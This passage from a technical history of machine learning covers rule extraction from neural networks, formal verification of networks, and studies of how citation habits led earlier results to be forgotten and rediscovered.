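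Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, noticed that the internal values of a well-trained network form clusters, and guessed that each cluster corresponds to a state of an automaton. They divide the range of each of the N internal values into q equal intervals, which gives qᴺ boxes. Starting from the box that contains the network's initial state, they feed in each possible symbol and record which box the network moves to. They repeat this from every new box until no more appear. A standard algorithm then merges states that behave identically.

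Dividing the range of each of eight internal values into three intervals gives 6,561 boxes, but the search usually visits only a small fraction of them. Different values of q, the number of intervals, can produce different automata. Omlin and Giles recommended starting with q = 2 and increasing it until the automaton classifies all the training strings correctly.

In one experiment, networks learned to imitate a randomly generated ten-state automaton, with 25 networks trained on each of five training sets. Networks trained on 1,000 strings misclassified 4.6% of random 1,000-symbol strings, while the automata extracted from them misclassified 0.02%. With 300 training strings, the error rates were 25.9% for the networks and 12.4% for the automata. A network's internal values become unstable over a long string, whereas an automaton is always in exactly one of its states.

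The automata thus recovered the intended rule very well but described the networks less completely. With 1,000 training strings, the networks and automata could both be wrong on at most 0.02% of the long strings, so the automata repeated less than 1% of the networks' mistakes. Converting the networks to automata had removed the instability that caused those mistakes.

### Why extraction was difficult

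All three methods had to avoid an exponential search. The M-of-N method grouped links, and TREPAN searched greedily, starting each M-of-N question from the best single condition and adding one condition at a time. In automaton extraction, the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of internal values, and a network with eight such values was very small even by the standards of the later 1990s.

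Distributed representations were another obstacle. In most trained networks, several units together represent a concept, and each unit helps represent several concepts, so a rule for a single unit may be correct but mean nothing to a reader. Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, instead used validity interval analysis to check rules against the whole network. Craven and Shavlik pointed out that he had no way to search for a concise set of rules to check.

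Fidelity also conflicts with comprehensibility. A tree with 15 questions may describe a network with 40 hidden units fairly well, but a more complicated network may need a tree too large for anyone to read.

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) partly solves the search problem with an algorithm that converts a network into a decision tree in polynomial time, faster than the best known algorithms for learning such trees from data or queries. The algorithm relies on the network's internal representations containing the tree's intermediate steps, so it does not help with a network whose behaviour no small tree can describe.

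### Local explanations and soft trees

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave up on describing the whole classifier. Their method, LIME, explains one answer at a time. To explain why a classifier assigned a text to a class, it removes words at random, runs the classifier on each altered text, and fits a simple linear model g that predicts the classifier's output f. It minimises

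Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

over the altered texts z, where the weight π(z) is larger for texts closer to the original. The model may use only a few words, so a person can read it. Such an explanation is a local surrogate, a simple stand-in that needs to match the classifier only near one input.

One classifier examined with LIME sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It was 94% accurate on test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. A classifier trained on the same newsgroup data was 57.3% accurate on a separate collection of texts about religion.

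In another experiment, they deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. They then showed its answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier at first, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw explanations of the answers, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

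LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, revives pedagogical extraction, and they cite Craven and Shavlik's 1996 paper as an example of learning an interpretable model from another model's predictions. They object that such models approximate the classifier everywhere at once and so may describe it poorly near a particular input. LIME instead fits a model near one input, but that model may be wrong about other inputs.

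Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, returned to describing the whole network. Each inner node of a soft decision tree multiplies the pixels by a set of weights w, adds a bias b, and sends the image down the right branch with probability σ(x·w + b). Each leaf holds the same class probabilities for every image. Because the branching is probabilistic, gradient descent can train the whole tree, using both the network's predictions and the true labels.

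On the MNIST digits, a decision tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the labels alone and 96.76% when also trained on the network's predictions. The network scored 99.21%. On positions from the game Connect Four, adding the network's predictions raised the tree's accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60%.

Frosst and Hinton reported accuracy but not fidelity. The MNIST error rates imply that the better tree agreed with the network on between about 96% and 97.5% of the digits, and that the network correctly classified at least three quarters of the digits the tree got wrong. The tree is easier to follow than the network because it makes only eight decisions per image. But each decision uses a weighted sum over hundreds of pixels, which is harder to read than an M-of-N question about a patient's symptoms.

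This work passes the first three tests for a rediscovery. Like Craven and Shavlik, Frosst and Hinton wanted an understandable tree that imitates a network, trained it on the network's outputs, and found it more accurate than a tree trained only on data. They also suggested generating artificial inputs for the network to label, as TREPAN had done. They described their approach as "a novel way" of reconciling accuracy with interpretability, and their 16 references include neither TREPAN nor any other rule extraction work from the 1990s.

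The fourth test is less clear. Their references include the LIME paper, which cites TREPAN. Hinton had worked on neural networks throughout the period, and Towell and Shavlik had followed his advice on training networks that are easier to interpret, so he may well have known about rule extraction. TREPAN is a forgotten result in this paper, but there is not enough evidence to call the paper a rediscovery. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) cites both literatures, including the work of Thrun and of Towell and Shavlik as well as recent work on distilling networks into trees.

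### Automata by asking questions

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, openly built on Omlin and Giles. They used L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. The algorithm learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether particular strings belong to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a string that it misclassifies.

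The first kind of question is easy to answer by running the trained network. For the second, the program compares the proposed automaton with a rough one built by dividing the network's internal values into boxes, much as Omlin and Giles did. When the two automata classify a string differently, the program runs the network on that string. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string goes back to L* as a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, the program splits one of its boxes in two and tries again. The number of boxes therefore grows only when there is evidence that the division is too coarse.

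For networks trained on seven standard small languages, the method found the correct automaton in under two seconds each. Weiss and colleagues also reran the 1996 method on larger networks, with 50 or more internal values. Even with two intervals per value, 50 values give about 10¹⁵ boxes. After 1,000 seconds, the 1996 method had often produced more than 60,000 states without completing an automaton. The new method produced small, accurate automata within 30 seconds.

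The new method could also find the mistakes that the 1996 automata had left out. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, had 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no mistakes in 400 seconds. Strings like this are adversarial inputs of a kind, although the method looks for strings that the network and an automaton classify differently, rather than for small changes to a correct example.

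The method failed to describe the email network. The last automaton it produced before running out of time had 134 states and was little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspected that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned. The method thus works best on networks that have properly learned a simple rule, and when applied to other networks it mainly shows that they have not learned one.

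The later work revives the earlier finding and credits it. It also goes further, using the comparison with an automaton to test the network.

### Rules from language models

Recent work applies all three of the survey's approaches to transformers, the networks behind today's language models. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) took a decompositional approach to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. They first used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal values into many "features", each active only occasionally. They then used the weights of the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, to derive rules for when a feature becomes active.

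A typical rule promotes the word "English" when a Canadian city appears earlier in the text and the latest word is "speaks". Another suppresses "English" if the city is Montreal. Some rules depend on which of two patterns occurs more often. About 100 rules of the first type described most features well, but they worked less well in the higher layers. The test was also fairly easy, since it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that did not activate it at all. With thousands of features, 100 rules for each would be far more than anyone could read.

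In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted much shorter rules from language models they had trained to classify text, for example as spam or toxic. Their method is eclectic. It translates the model's internal values into words, selects the few words that best separate the model's two answers, and fits a rule to those answers. On average across six two-class tasks, a rule using one word agreed with the model 76.7% of the time, and a rule using 16 words agreed 88.8% of the time. Always giving the model's most common answer would have agreed between 50% and 57.2% of the time.

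A reader who takes the variables literally could easily misunderstand a rule. In one example, the variables "worse" and "amazing" were both active for a text that contained neither word.

Gao and colleagues also tested the rules on 281 examples that the models had misclassified, and the rules gave the model's answer for 66.2% of them. When they refitted the rules to the correct labels instead of the model's answers, keeping the same variables, overall fidelity was almost unchanged at 88.7%, and agreement on the mistakes was still 63.7%. So the rules' ability to predict mistakes comes mostly from the choice of variables. Exponential search also remains a problem. They proved that finding the smallest set of variables for a given fidelity is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case, and they used a ranking as a shortcut.

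Others have applied the pedagogical approach to language models that grade essays. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) describes simpler models that accounted for between 81% and 95% of the variation in the grader's scores on new essays. The paper treats fidelity as a precondition for interpreting an explanation, and cites the LIME paper on why fidelity is important. Towell and Shavlik had already measured fidelity for the same reason in 1993.

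High fidelity does not show that the network works the way the rules do. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, object that most rule extraction produces substitutes with no link to the network's internal mechanisms. Their method looks for a few internal activations that a rule depends on, then switches them off to see whether the corresponding behaviour breaks down. They found these activations more reliably when the rule was close to faithful, so a rule with low fidelity is also a poor guide to finding them.

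## Proving what a network does over a range of inputs

Rules that agree with a network on every test input may still disagree with it on an untested one. Similarly, a network may make mistakes that a search failed to find. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a small network seemed robust on an image of a handwritten 8. A gradient attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.1 ran for 200 steps with ten random restarts, and the network still classified the worst image the attack found as an 8. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same limit that the network classified as a 2.

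In neural network verification, the user specifies a range of inputs and a property of the output, and a program tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the range. Thrun did this for rules extracted from networks, first in a 1993 technical report on "provably correct" rules and then in his 1995 paper.

### Passing a range through the layers

Suppose a network has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output:

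h = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and y = 2h − 0.1

The hidden unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Is y positive whenever x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3? This box contains infinitely many inputs, but a few lines of arithmetic cover them all:

1. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.
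2. The ReLU does not change positive numbers, so h is also between 0.1 and 0.5.
3. Doubling h and subtracting 0.1 puts y between 0.1 and 0.9.

So y is positive for every input in the box. This procedure is now called interval bound propagation, and its rules come from interval arithmetic, which mathematicians developed decades earlier to track rounding errors.

Gowal and colleagues describe each range by its centre μ and its radius r. For a layer with weights W and biases b, the new values are

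μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. In the example, the centres 0.5 and 0.2 give a difference of 0.3, and the two radii of 0.1 add up to 0.2, which is again the range from 0.1 to 0.5. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

If every input has radius ε, a weighted sum of n inputs has radius εmn, where m is the mean absolute value of the weights. The best adversarial attack shifts the sum by the same amount, so the bound is exact. It becomes too wide only when several layers follow one another.

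### Validity interval analysis

Thrun's method, validity interval analysis, passes ranges in both directions. To test the rule "if the input lies in this box, the class is C", it works as follows:

1. Give every unit a range, using 0 to 1 for a logistic unit about which nothing is known.
2. Assume that the rule is false, by limiting the output to values that mean "not C".
3. Going forwards, find the smallest and largest weighted sum that the current ranges allow for each unit, and narrow the unit's range accordingly.
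4. Going backwards, find the smallest and largest value of each unit that is compatible with the ranges in the layer above, and narrow its range too.
5. Repeat until the ranges stop shrinking or one of them becomes empty.

An empty range is a contradiction. It means that no input in the box can produce "not C", which proves the rule.

The example assumes that y is at most 0. Going backwards, this means h is at most 0.05. But going forwards from the inputs, h is at least 0.1, so the assumption is false and y is always positive.

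If x₂ may be as high as 0.5, the forward pass shows only that h is at least 0, and there is no contradiction. The backward pass still narrows the ranges. Since x₁ − x₂ can be at most 0.05 and x₁ is at least 0.4, x₂ must be at least 0.35. Since x₂ is at most 0.5, x₁ can be at most 0.55. Any exception to the rule must lie in this smaller box. The point (0.4, 0.5) is an exception, with an output of −0.1.

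Thrun's networks had logistic units, so he used the inverse of the logistic curve to turn limits on a unit's output into limits on its weighted sum. All the conditions within a layer are then linear, so the simplex algorithm, a standard method for such problems, can find the smallest and largest values that satisfy them.

He also needed candidate rules to test. One approach starts from a single training example and enlarges the box around it as long as the proof succeeds. The other starts with a very general rule, such as "every input belongs to C", and splits the box whenever a proof fails.

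Thrun tried the first approach on a network with five hidden units that predicted the position of a robot arm from the angles of its five joints. He wanted rules specifying which angles keep the arm clear of the table. One rule classified the arm as safe whenever the second joint was at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°, regardless of the other joints' angles. It covered 17.1% of all possible positions. The first 100 rules covered 47.8% on average, but 10,000 covered only 84.4%, because only small boxes fit close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

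These proofs apply to the network, which only approximated the arm. Even with a provably correct rule, the real arm could hit the table if the network's prediction was wrong.

### Why the bounds can be too wide

If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. The same thing happens in a network when two hidden units both compute max(0, x) and the output is their difference. The computed range always contains the true one, so a successful proof is valid, but when a proof fails, the property may still hold.

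Thrun's backward passes solve this particular case. If the output were at least 0.5, the first unit would have to be at least 0.5 and the second at most 0.5, so x could only be 0.5. But at that point both units output 0.5 and their difference is 0, so the output is always below 0.5.

Validity interval analysis cannot rule out every impossible output. Suppose three hidden units compute x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1, and the output is the third unit minus the other two. The output is always 0, but the method cannot rule out 0.1 because it considers each layer separately, and the contradiction appears only when both layers are considered together. Thrun acknowledged that treating layers separately made the method too conservative and could prevent it from confirming correct rules.

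One remedy is to split the input range. Cutting the range of x into ten equal pieces reduces the computed range of x − x to between −0.1 and 0.1 on each piece. But splitting each of five inputs into ten pieces produces 100,000 boxes, and doing the same for every pixel of a 784-pixel image produces 10^784, which is too many to check. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a method by Corsi and colleagues that repeatedly halves input ranges and reports the percentage of the input space where a network violates a property. Thrun's coverage figures are a similar measure.

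Another remedy is to bound each unit by linear formulas in the inputs instead of fixed numbers, so that the two x's cancel. Most of the best current tools use some version of this method.

### Exact answers for ReLU networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that can, at least in principle, always determine whether a property holds, so a failed proof means the property is false. A ReLU network is linear once we fix which ReLUs are active and which output 0, and the simplex algorithm can then check the property exactly. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ such combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

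Reluplex avoids most case splits by postponing the choice between treating a unit as active or inactive. It lets a unit's values temporarily break the ReLU rule while it searches for an input that violates the property, then repairs them. It considers the two cases separately only after it has repaired the same unit five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each value. Katz and colleagues found that after they had split on about 10% of the units, the narrowed ranges often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

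As in Thrun's validity interval analysis, a lower bound above an upper bound is a contradiction, which lets Reluplex rule out the case it is checking. If it rules out every case, the property holds. If the property is false, Reluplex finds an input that violates it, whereas Thrun's method can only fail to find a proof.

Reluplex's main test was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers had explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks that took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. In a total of about 11 hours, Reluplex proved two properties for 42 of the networks, both stating that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. It took more than four and a half days to prove a third property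 for 41 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four.

Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so Katz and colleagues did not claim that its proofs were completely certain. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026), which extracts formulas from a network with interval arithmetic, rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Its guarantee still applies to an idealised network that computes with exact numbers, and extending that guarantee to the program that actually runs would take a further argument.

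### Training networks that are easy to verify

Gowal and colleagues kept the simplest bounds and changed the network instead. For each training image, they computed the range of every output when each pixel could change by up to ε. They then took the worst case, in which the correct class has its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. If the correct class still wins, the network's answer is proved for the whole box. Training minimises

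κ × (error on the ordinary outputs) + (1 − κ) × (error on the worst-case outputs)

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to ½, while ε rises from 0. Gowal and colleagues found it essential to increase ε slowly.

They also dealt with part of the x − x problem by bounding the difference between two outputs directly. The last layer's outputs depend on the same hidden units, so bounding each output separately and then subtracting the bounds loses information.

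On MNIST digits with ε = 0.3, the verified error rate was 8.05%, compared with 19.32% for the best earlier method. For almost 92% of the test digits, there is therefore a proof that no permitted change makes the network wrong. An exact solver produced the 8.05% figure, but interval bounds alone gave 8.21%. Exact methods added little because the networks had adapted so well to the crude bounds. The smallest of these networks took 3.5 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a rival method with guarantees.

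The guarantees come with lower accuracy. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the network misclassified 84.04% of the unaltered test images, compared with 48.84% for an ordinary network. It had a verified correct answer for only about 6% of the images, even when the allowed changes were limited to one brightness level out of 256.

### The verification competitions

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared verification tools every year since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists α,β-CROWN in first place. This tool uses a graphics processor (GPU) to compute linear bounds and splits the problem when the bounds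 are too wide.

It won again in July 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track tasks with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple entry, which tries a gradient attack and then linear bounds without splitting, solved 1,551.

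The aircraft networks are no longer difficult to verify. Three tools solved all 186 tasks within a limit of about two minutes per task. Agate, a new tool that computes plain interval bounds and splits the input box, proved 85 of the 139 properties that hold.

Over eight years, verified accuracy on images improved a lot for very small pixel changes but only slightly for somewhat larger ones. Gowal and colleagues could verify correct answers for 50.0% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs when each pixel could change by 2/255, and for 32.0% at 8/255. The best networks that Ladner and colleagues describe reach 66.0% and 35.5%. These networks are also hard to verify. The winner solved only 38 of 60 tasks based on them and on similar networks, though the organisers had deliberately included tasks that it had previously failed to finish.

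The tools themselves have bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such failures, mostly because of a late programming error. The organisers would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

### Common mathematics and a forgotten method

In 1993, Thrun proved rules such as "every input in this box belongs to class C." Verifiers prove the same kind of rule today when they show that no small change to an image alters the network's answer. By enlarging a box around a training example, Thrun in effect measured how much the input could change without altering the answer. Researchers still prove such rules by assuming the opposite, narrowing ranges and splitting boxes. They have since added exact solvers, linear bounds across several layers, training for tight bounds and GPU computation.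 Exact verification can still take exponential time in the worst case.

The 2026 competition report does not cite Thrun among its 144 references, and Gowal and colleagues mention no work from the 1990s in their review of related research. This is weak evidence that Thrun's work was forgotten, because a competition report mostly cites the tools that took part, and Gowal and colleagues say that their bounds derive from interval arithmetic, which is older than either line of work.

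Thrun's forward step gives the same result as interval arithmetic when the only conditions are the ranges in the layer below. But he cites no work on interval arithmetic, and for linear programming he cites a general handbook of numerical methods, so he probably reached the calculation without starting from interval arithmetic. Interval bound propagation applies a well-known tool to a new purpose, so "rediscovery" is the wrong word for it. Thrun's paper does not contain the main finding of 2018, that training can make crude bounds tight.

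Rule extraction itself is a clearer case of forgetting. Researchers in that field kept looking for reliable rules. D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), for example, presented what they called a sound approach in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*. *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) still summarised Thrun's validity interval analysis, and *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) cited both Reluplex and early work on extracting automata. Yet Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, wrote that, as far as the author knew, nobody had tried to verify extracted rules before, and the paper's 16 references do not include Thrun.

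Wurm's own new results show that checking a rule against a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample refutes a rule, but no known algorithm can quickly confirm every rule that is true. Wurm also proved that no finite set of the usual if-then rules can determine every output of a ReLU network exactly, unless the network always gives the same output. Thrun had run into a related limit in practice, when 10,000 rules left 15.6% of the robot arm's positions uncovered.

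Wurm's paper is not a rediscovery, because the findings differ. But validity interval analysis does exactly what Wurm believed nobody had attempted, so it counts as a forgotten result in this case. Unusually, the evidence that it was forgotten is Wurm's own statement.

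## Citation habits as a cause

An obvious explanation for the omissions is that machine learning researchers read and cite only what is new. Set out in full, this argument has three premises:

1. Machine learning papers cite mostly recent work.
2. Relevant older work existed, and later authors could have found it.
3. Citing it would have changed what they did.

If all three premises are true, citation habits caused the forgetting, and the forgetting did some harm. The third premise is a separate question, because a result can drop out of reference lists without much harm. The first two concern how people read and search, and there is a good deal of evidence on both.

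### How old the cited papers are

The usual measure is citation age, the year of the citing paper minus the year of the cited one. A 2014 paper citing Linden and Kindermann (1989) would have one citation aged 25. Most studies of citation age cover natural language processing (NLP), because the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) keeps a free archive of papers going back to the 1960s. There is less evidence about computer vision and general machine learning, where most of the forgotten results belong.

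Bollmann and Elliott (2020), in *On Forgetting to Cite Older Papers*, extracted about 265,000 references from 8,722 papers in ACL conferences and journals. The mean age of a citation fell from 7.69 years in 2013 to 5.53 in 2019, and the median fell from 6 to 3. However, reference lists also grew longer, mostly because they included more papers up to three years old. The average paper in 2019 still cited about as many papers at least 15 years old as the average paper in 2010.

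People began citing different old papers. One that was popular in 2019 was Ronald Williams's 1992 paper on reinforcement learning, which nobody in the sample had cited before 2016. Williams also wrote the first paper on network inversion. After 2013, citations of old work also covered a narrowing range of papers.

Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, covered a longer period, with about 71,500 NLP papers up to 2021. The share of references at least ten years old peaked at about 30% in 2014 and fell to about 17.5% in 2021. They called the problem "citational amnesia", the tendency not to cite enough relevant good work from the past. They acknowledged that they could not measure this directly, since publication dates do not show which old papers were relevant or good.

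They also proposed an index of how widely citations are spread over time. As printed, its formula gives the highest score when all the papers in a year have the same mean citation age, which seems inconsistent with calling it a measure of diversity. The share of old references is easier to interpret.

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, replied that NLP was nothing special. (This is Hoa Nguyen, not the Nguyen of the fooling images.) They compared about 300,000 papers from 15 fields on the preprint server arXiv. Their figures for computer science show how closely citation age follows growth:

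| Field | Papers in 2013 | Papers in 2022 | Mean citation age in 2013 | Mean citation age in 2022 | Change in age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 219 | 7,133 | 10.90 | 6.15 | −44% |
| Computer vision | 662 | 14,625 | 9.54 | 5.93 | −38% |
| Machine learning | 696 | 13,754 | 10.91 | 7.61 | −30% |
| Cryptography and security | 460 | 2,843 | 9.71 | 7.59 | −22% |
| Networking | 778 | 1,313 | 7.33 | 6.77 | −8% |
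| Data structures and algorithms | 704 | 1,237 | 12.95 | 14.23 | +10% |
| Information theory | 1,963 | 2,541 | 9.70 | 10.01 | +3% |
| General AI | 1,383 | 2,114 | 17.61 | 7.24 | −59% |

Among the four fields that grew most, the faster a field grew, the more its mean citation age fell. In the three non-AI fields that less than doubled in size, it changed by 10% or less. General AI is the exception. Its 2013 figures look odd, since the field had only 663 papers the next year, with a mean citation age of 12.21. Perhaps someone uploaded a batch of old papers in 2013. Nguyen and Eger's headline finding, that citation age in AI "roughly halved", depends heavily on general AI's 2013 citation age. The average for the other three AI fields fell by 37%.

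### How growth lowers the average

A field's mean citation age can fall even if nobody's citation habits change. Suppose a field has published 100 papers a year for ten years, and each new paper cites 20 of the 1,000 existing papers at random. The mean age of a reference is 5.5 years. Each new paper has a 2% chance of citing any particular old one, so an old paper gets two citations a year on average.

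Now suppose the field had instead published 400 papers a year for the last three of those years. There are 1,900 papers to choose from, and 1,200 of them are at most three years old. The mean age of a reference falls by almost a third, to 3.8 years, although authors choose exactly as before. The chance that a new paper cites a particular old one falls to about 1%, but 400 new papers now appear each year, so the old paper gets about four citations a year instead of two.

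If authors also lengthened their lists from 20 references to 38, the chance would return to 2%. Bollmann and Elliott observed roughly this in NLP, where longer lists let authors cite the new papers without dropping the old ones.

In this model, growth lowers the mean only while the growth rate is rising. A field that has long grown at a constant rate keeps the same mix of young and old papers. This fits the findings of Pan, Petersen and colleagues (2016) in *The Memory of Science*, which analyzed 32.6 million publications from 1965 to 2012. The total number of references doubled about every 12 years, but the share going to papers between roughly 6 and 50 years old rose by a quarter.

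Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues (2015), in *Attention decay in science*, tested the effect of growth more directly in medicine, biology, chemistry and physics. They found that citations to a paper faded faster in recent decades when time was measured in years, but that the rate hardly changed when time was measured by the number of papers published.

Random choice is too simple an explanation, because papers also go out of date. *A model for reference list length of scholarly articles* (2023) attributes the preference for recent references to both growth and obsolescence, and argues that growth alone cannot explain it. Papers can also go uncited because they are obsolete rather than forgotten, such as one reporting a 1991 speed record for reading zip codes.

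Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, disagreed with Nguyen and Eger. They sampled papers published between 1980 and 2023 in 20 fields and found that many fields, including some outside computing, had begun citing old work less. In NLP, the share of references older than ten years had fallen by 12.8% from its peak, and in machine learning it had fallen by 5.5%. To allow for growth in the number of papers, they divided each field's mean citation age by the logarithm of its paper count. This adjusted measure still fell by 10.4% in NLP, and they concluded that growth was not the main cause.

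But this adjustment works in the wrong direction. If a field grows from 1,000 papers to 10,000 and its citation age stays at ten years, the logarithm rises from 3 to 4 and the adjusted age falls by 25%. Because the adjusted age can fall when only the field's size has changed, a fall is not evidence of a cause other than size.

Wahle and colleagues' correlations provide a better argument. The number of computer science papers rose from 2000 to 2020, while citation age rose until 2010 and then fell. Growth alone would not produce both patterns unless its rate changed a lot. Easier access to old papers online probably raised citation ages in the first decade, and deep learning then made much of the older literature seem irrelevant.

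Later studies confirm that AI papers tend to cite recent work, but they don't settle why. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, the mean citation age was 4.79 years for papers with industry funding and 5.03 for papers with no declared funding. The gap is about three months, so industry funding explains little of this preference for recent work.

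*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) makes a more telling comparison, between two fields that face similar problems. Reward models score the outputs of language models during training, and evaluation metrics score them afterwards. In 2025, the average citation was 3.6 years old in papers on reward models and 5.0 years old in papers on metrics. In the reward model papers, 62.2% of citations were to work less than two years old, although there is an older literature on a closely related question.

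### Famous papers and obscure ones

As a field grows, its most-cited papers also receive a larger share of citations. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the less-cited half's share fell from 43.7% to a little over 20%.

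In the largest fields, the most-cited papers kept their citations from one year to the next, while papers just outside the top 1% lost about 17% a year. Chu and Evans think that overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of new work by relating it to a few well-known papers. They cannot rule out other causes from their data, although the effect of field size remained after they controlled for the passage of time.

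Their main worry is that new ideas cannot break through. But the same mechanism would keep obscure old papers obscure, and it fits the forgotten results better than a simple preference for recent work does. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, cited the famous LeNet-5 paper but not the much less famous work by Lee or by Bromley and Denker. Similarly, NLP researchers kept citing old papers but concentrated those citations on fewer of them.

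Machine learning is now large enough for this to matter. Submissions to ICLR, one of its main conferences, grew from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, according to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026).

The first premise is therefore true, but the dates make the decline in citing old work unlikely to be the main cause. The best-known papers on adversarial examples, fooling images and inversion appeared in 2013 and 2014. In those years, old work made up a larger share of citations in NLP papers than at any other time since at least 1990, and most of the decline in vision and machine learning had not yet happened. The decline could have affected Frosst and Hinton in 2017 or Gowal and colleagues in 2018, but it is unlikely to have affected Szegedy and colleagues in 2013.

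Rediscovery also happened when the field was small, long before researchers had thousands of submissions to keep up with. Linden and Kindermann rediscovered Williams's algorithm only three years after he published it.

### What the reference lists contain

The second premise requires looking at individual papers. The table compares nine later papers with their closest early counterparts.

| Later paper | Early counterpart | Credit for the early work |
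|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Searches for inputs near class boundaries: Linden and Kindermann, 1989; Hwang and colleagues, 1990 | None |
| Simonyan and colleagues, 2013 | Network inversion: Williams, 1986; Linden and Kindermann, 1989 | None |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2014 | Confident answers to rubbish: Linden and Kindermann, 1989; Lee, 1991; Vasconcelos, 1995 | None; cites LeCun's group, 1998, only for the network |
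| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Rubbish class and RBF units: Lee, 1991; Bromley and Denker, 1993; LeCun's group, 1998 | Partial: LeCun's group only |
| Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014 | Network inversion: Williams, 1986; Linden and Kindermann, 1989; Lu and colleagues, 1999 | Full |
| Frosst and Hinton, 2017 | Trees that imitate networks: Craven and Shavlik, 1996 | None |
| Weiss and colleagues, 2017 | Automata from recurrent networks: Omlin and Giles, 1996 | Full |
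| Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | Passing ranges through a network: Thrun, 1995 | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2019 | Negative training: Linden and Kindermann, 1989; Bromley and Denker, 1993 | None |

Of the nine papers, two fully credit the early work, one gives it partial credit and six give it none. This report includes all nine because they resemble early work, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often machine learning papers omit their predecessors. Some omissions are also more serious than others. Gowal's and Hendrycks's groups had main findings that were not in the early papers, while Nguyen and colleagues repeated an early finding almost exactly.

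Some of the missing sources were easy to find. Nguyen and colleagues could have found the rubbish class through the LeNet-5 paper, and Frosst and Hinton could have found Craven and Shavlik through the LIME paper. In 2014, the year of the fooling images, Mahendran and Vedaldi found three papers on inversion, including the one by Linden and Kindermann that also described the problem of rubbish inputs, so an ordinary literature search could evidently find them.

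So the second premise holds for inversion, rubbish inputs and decision trees, but it is less certain for Thrun's interval method. Surveys of rule extraction still described that method in 2010, though researchers working on adversarial examples had little reason to read them.

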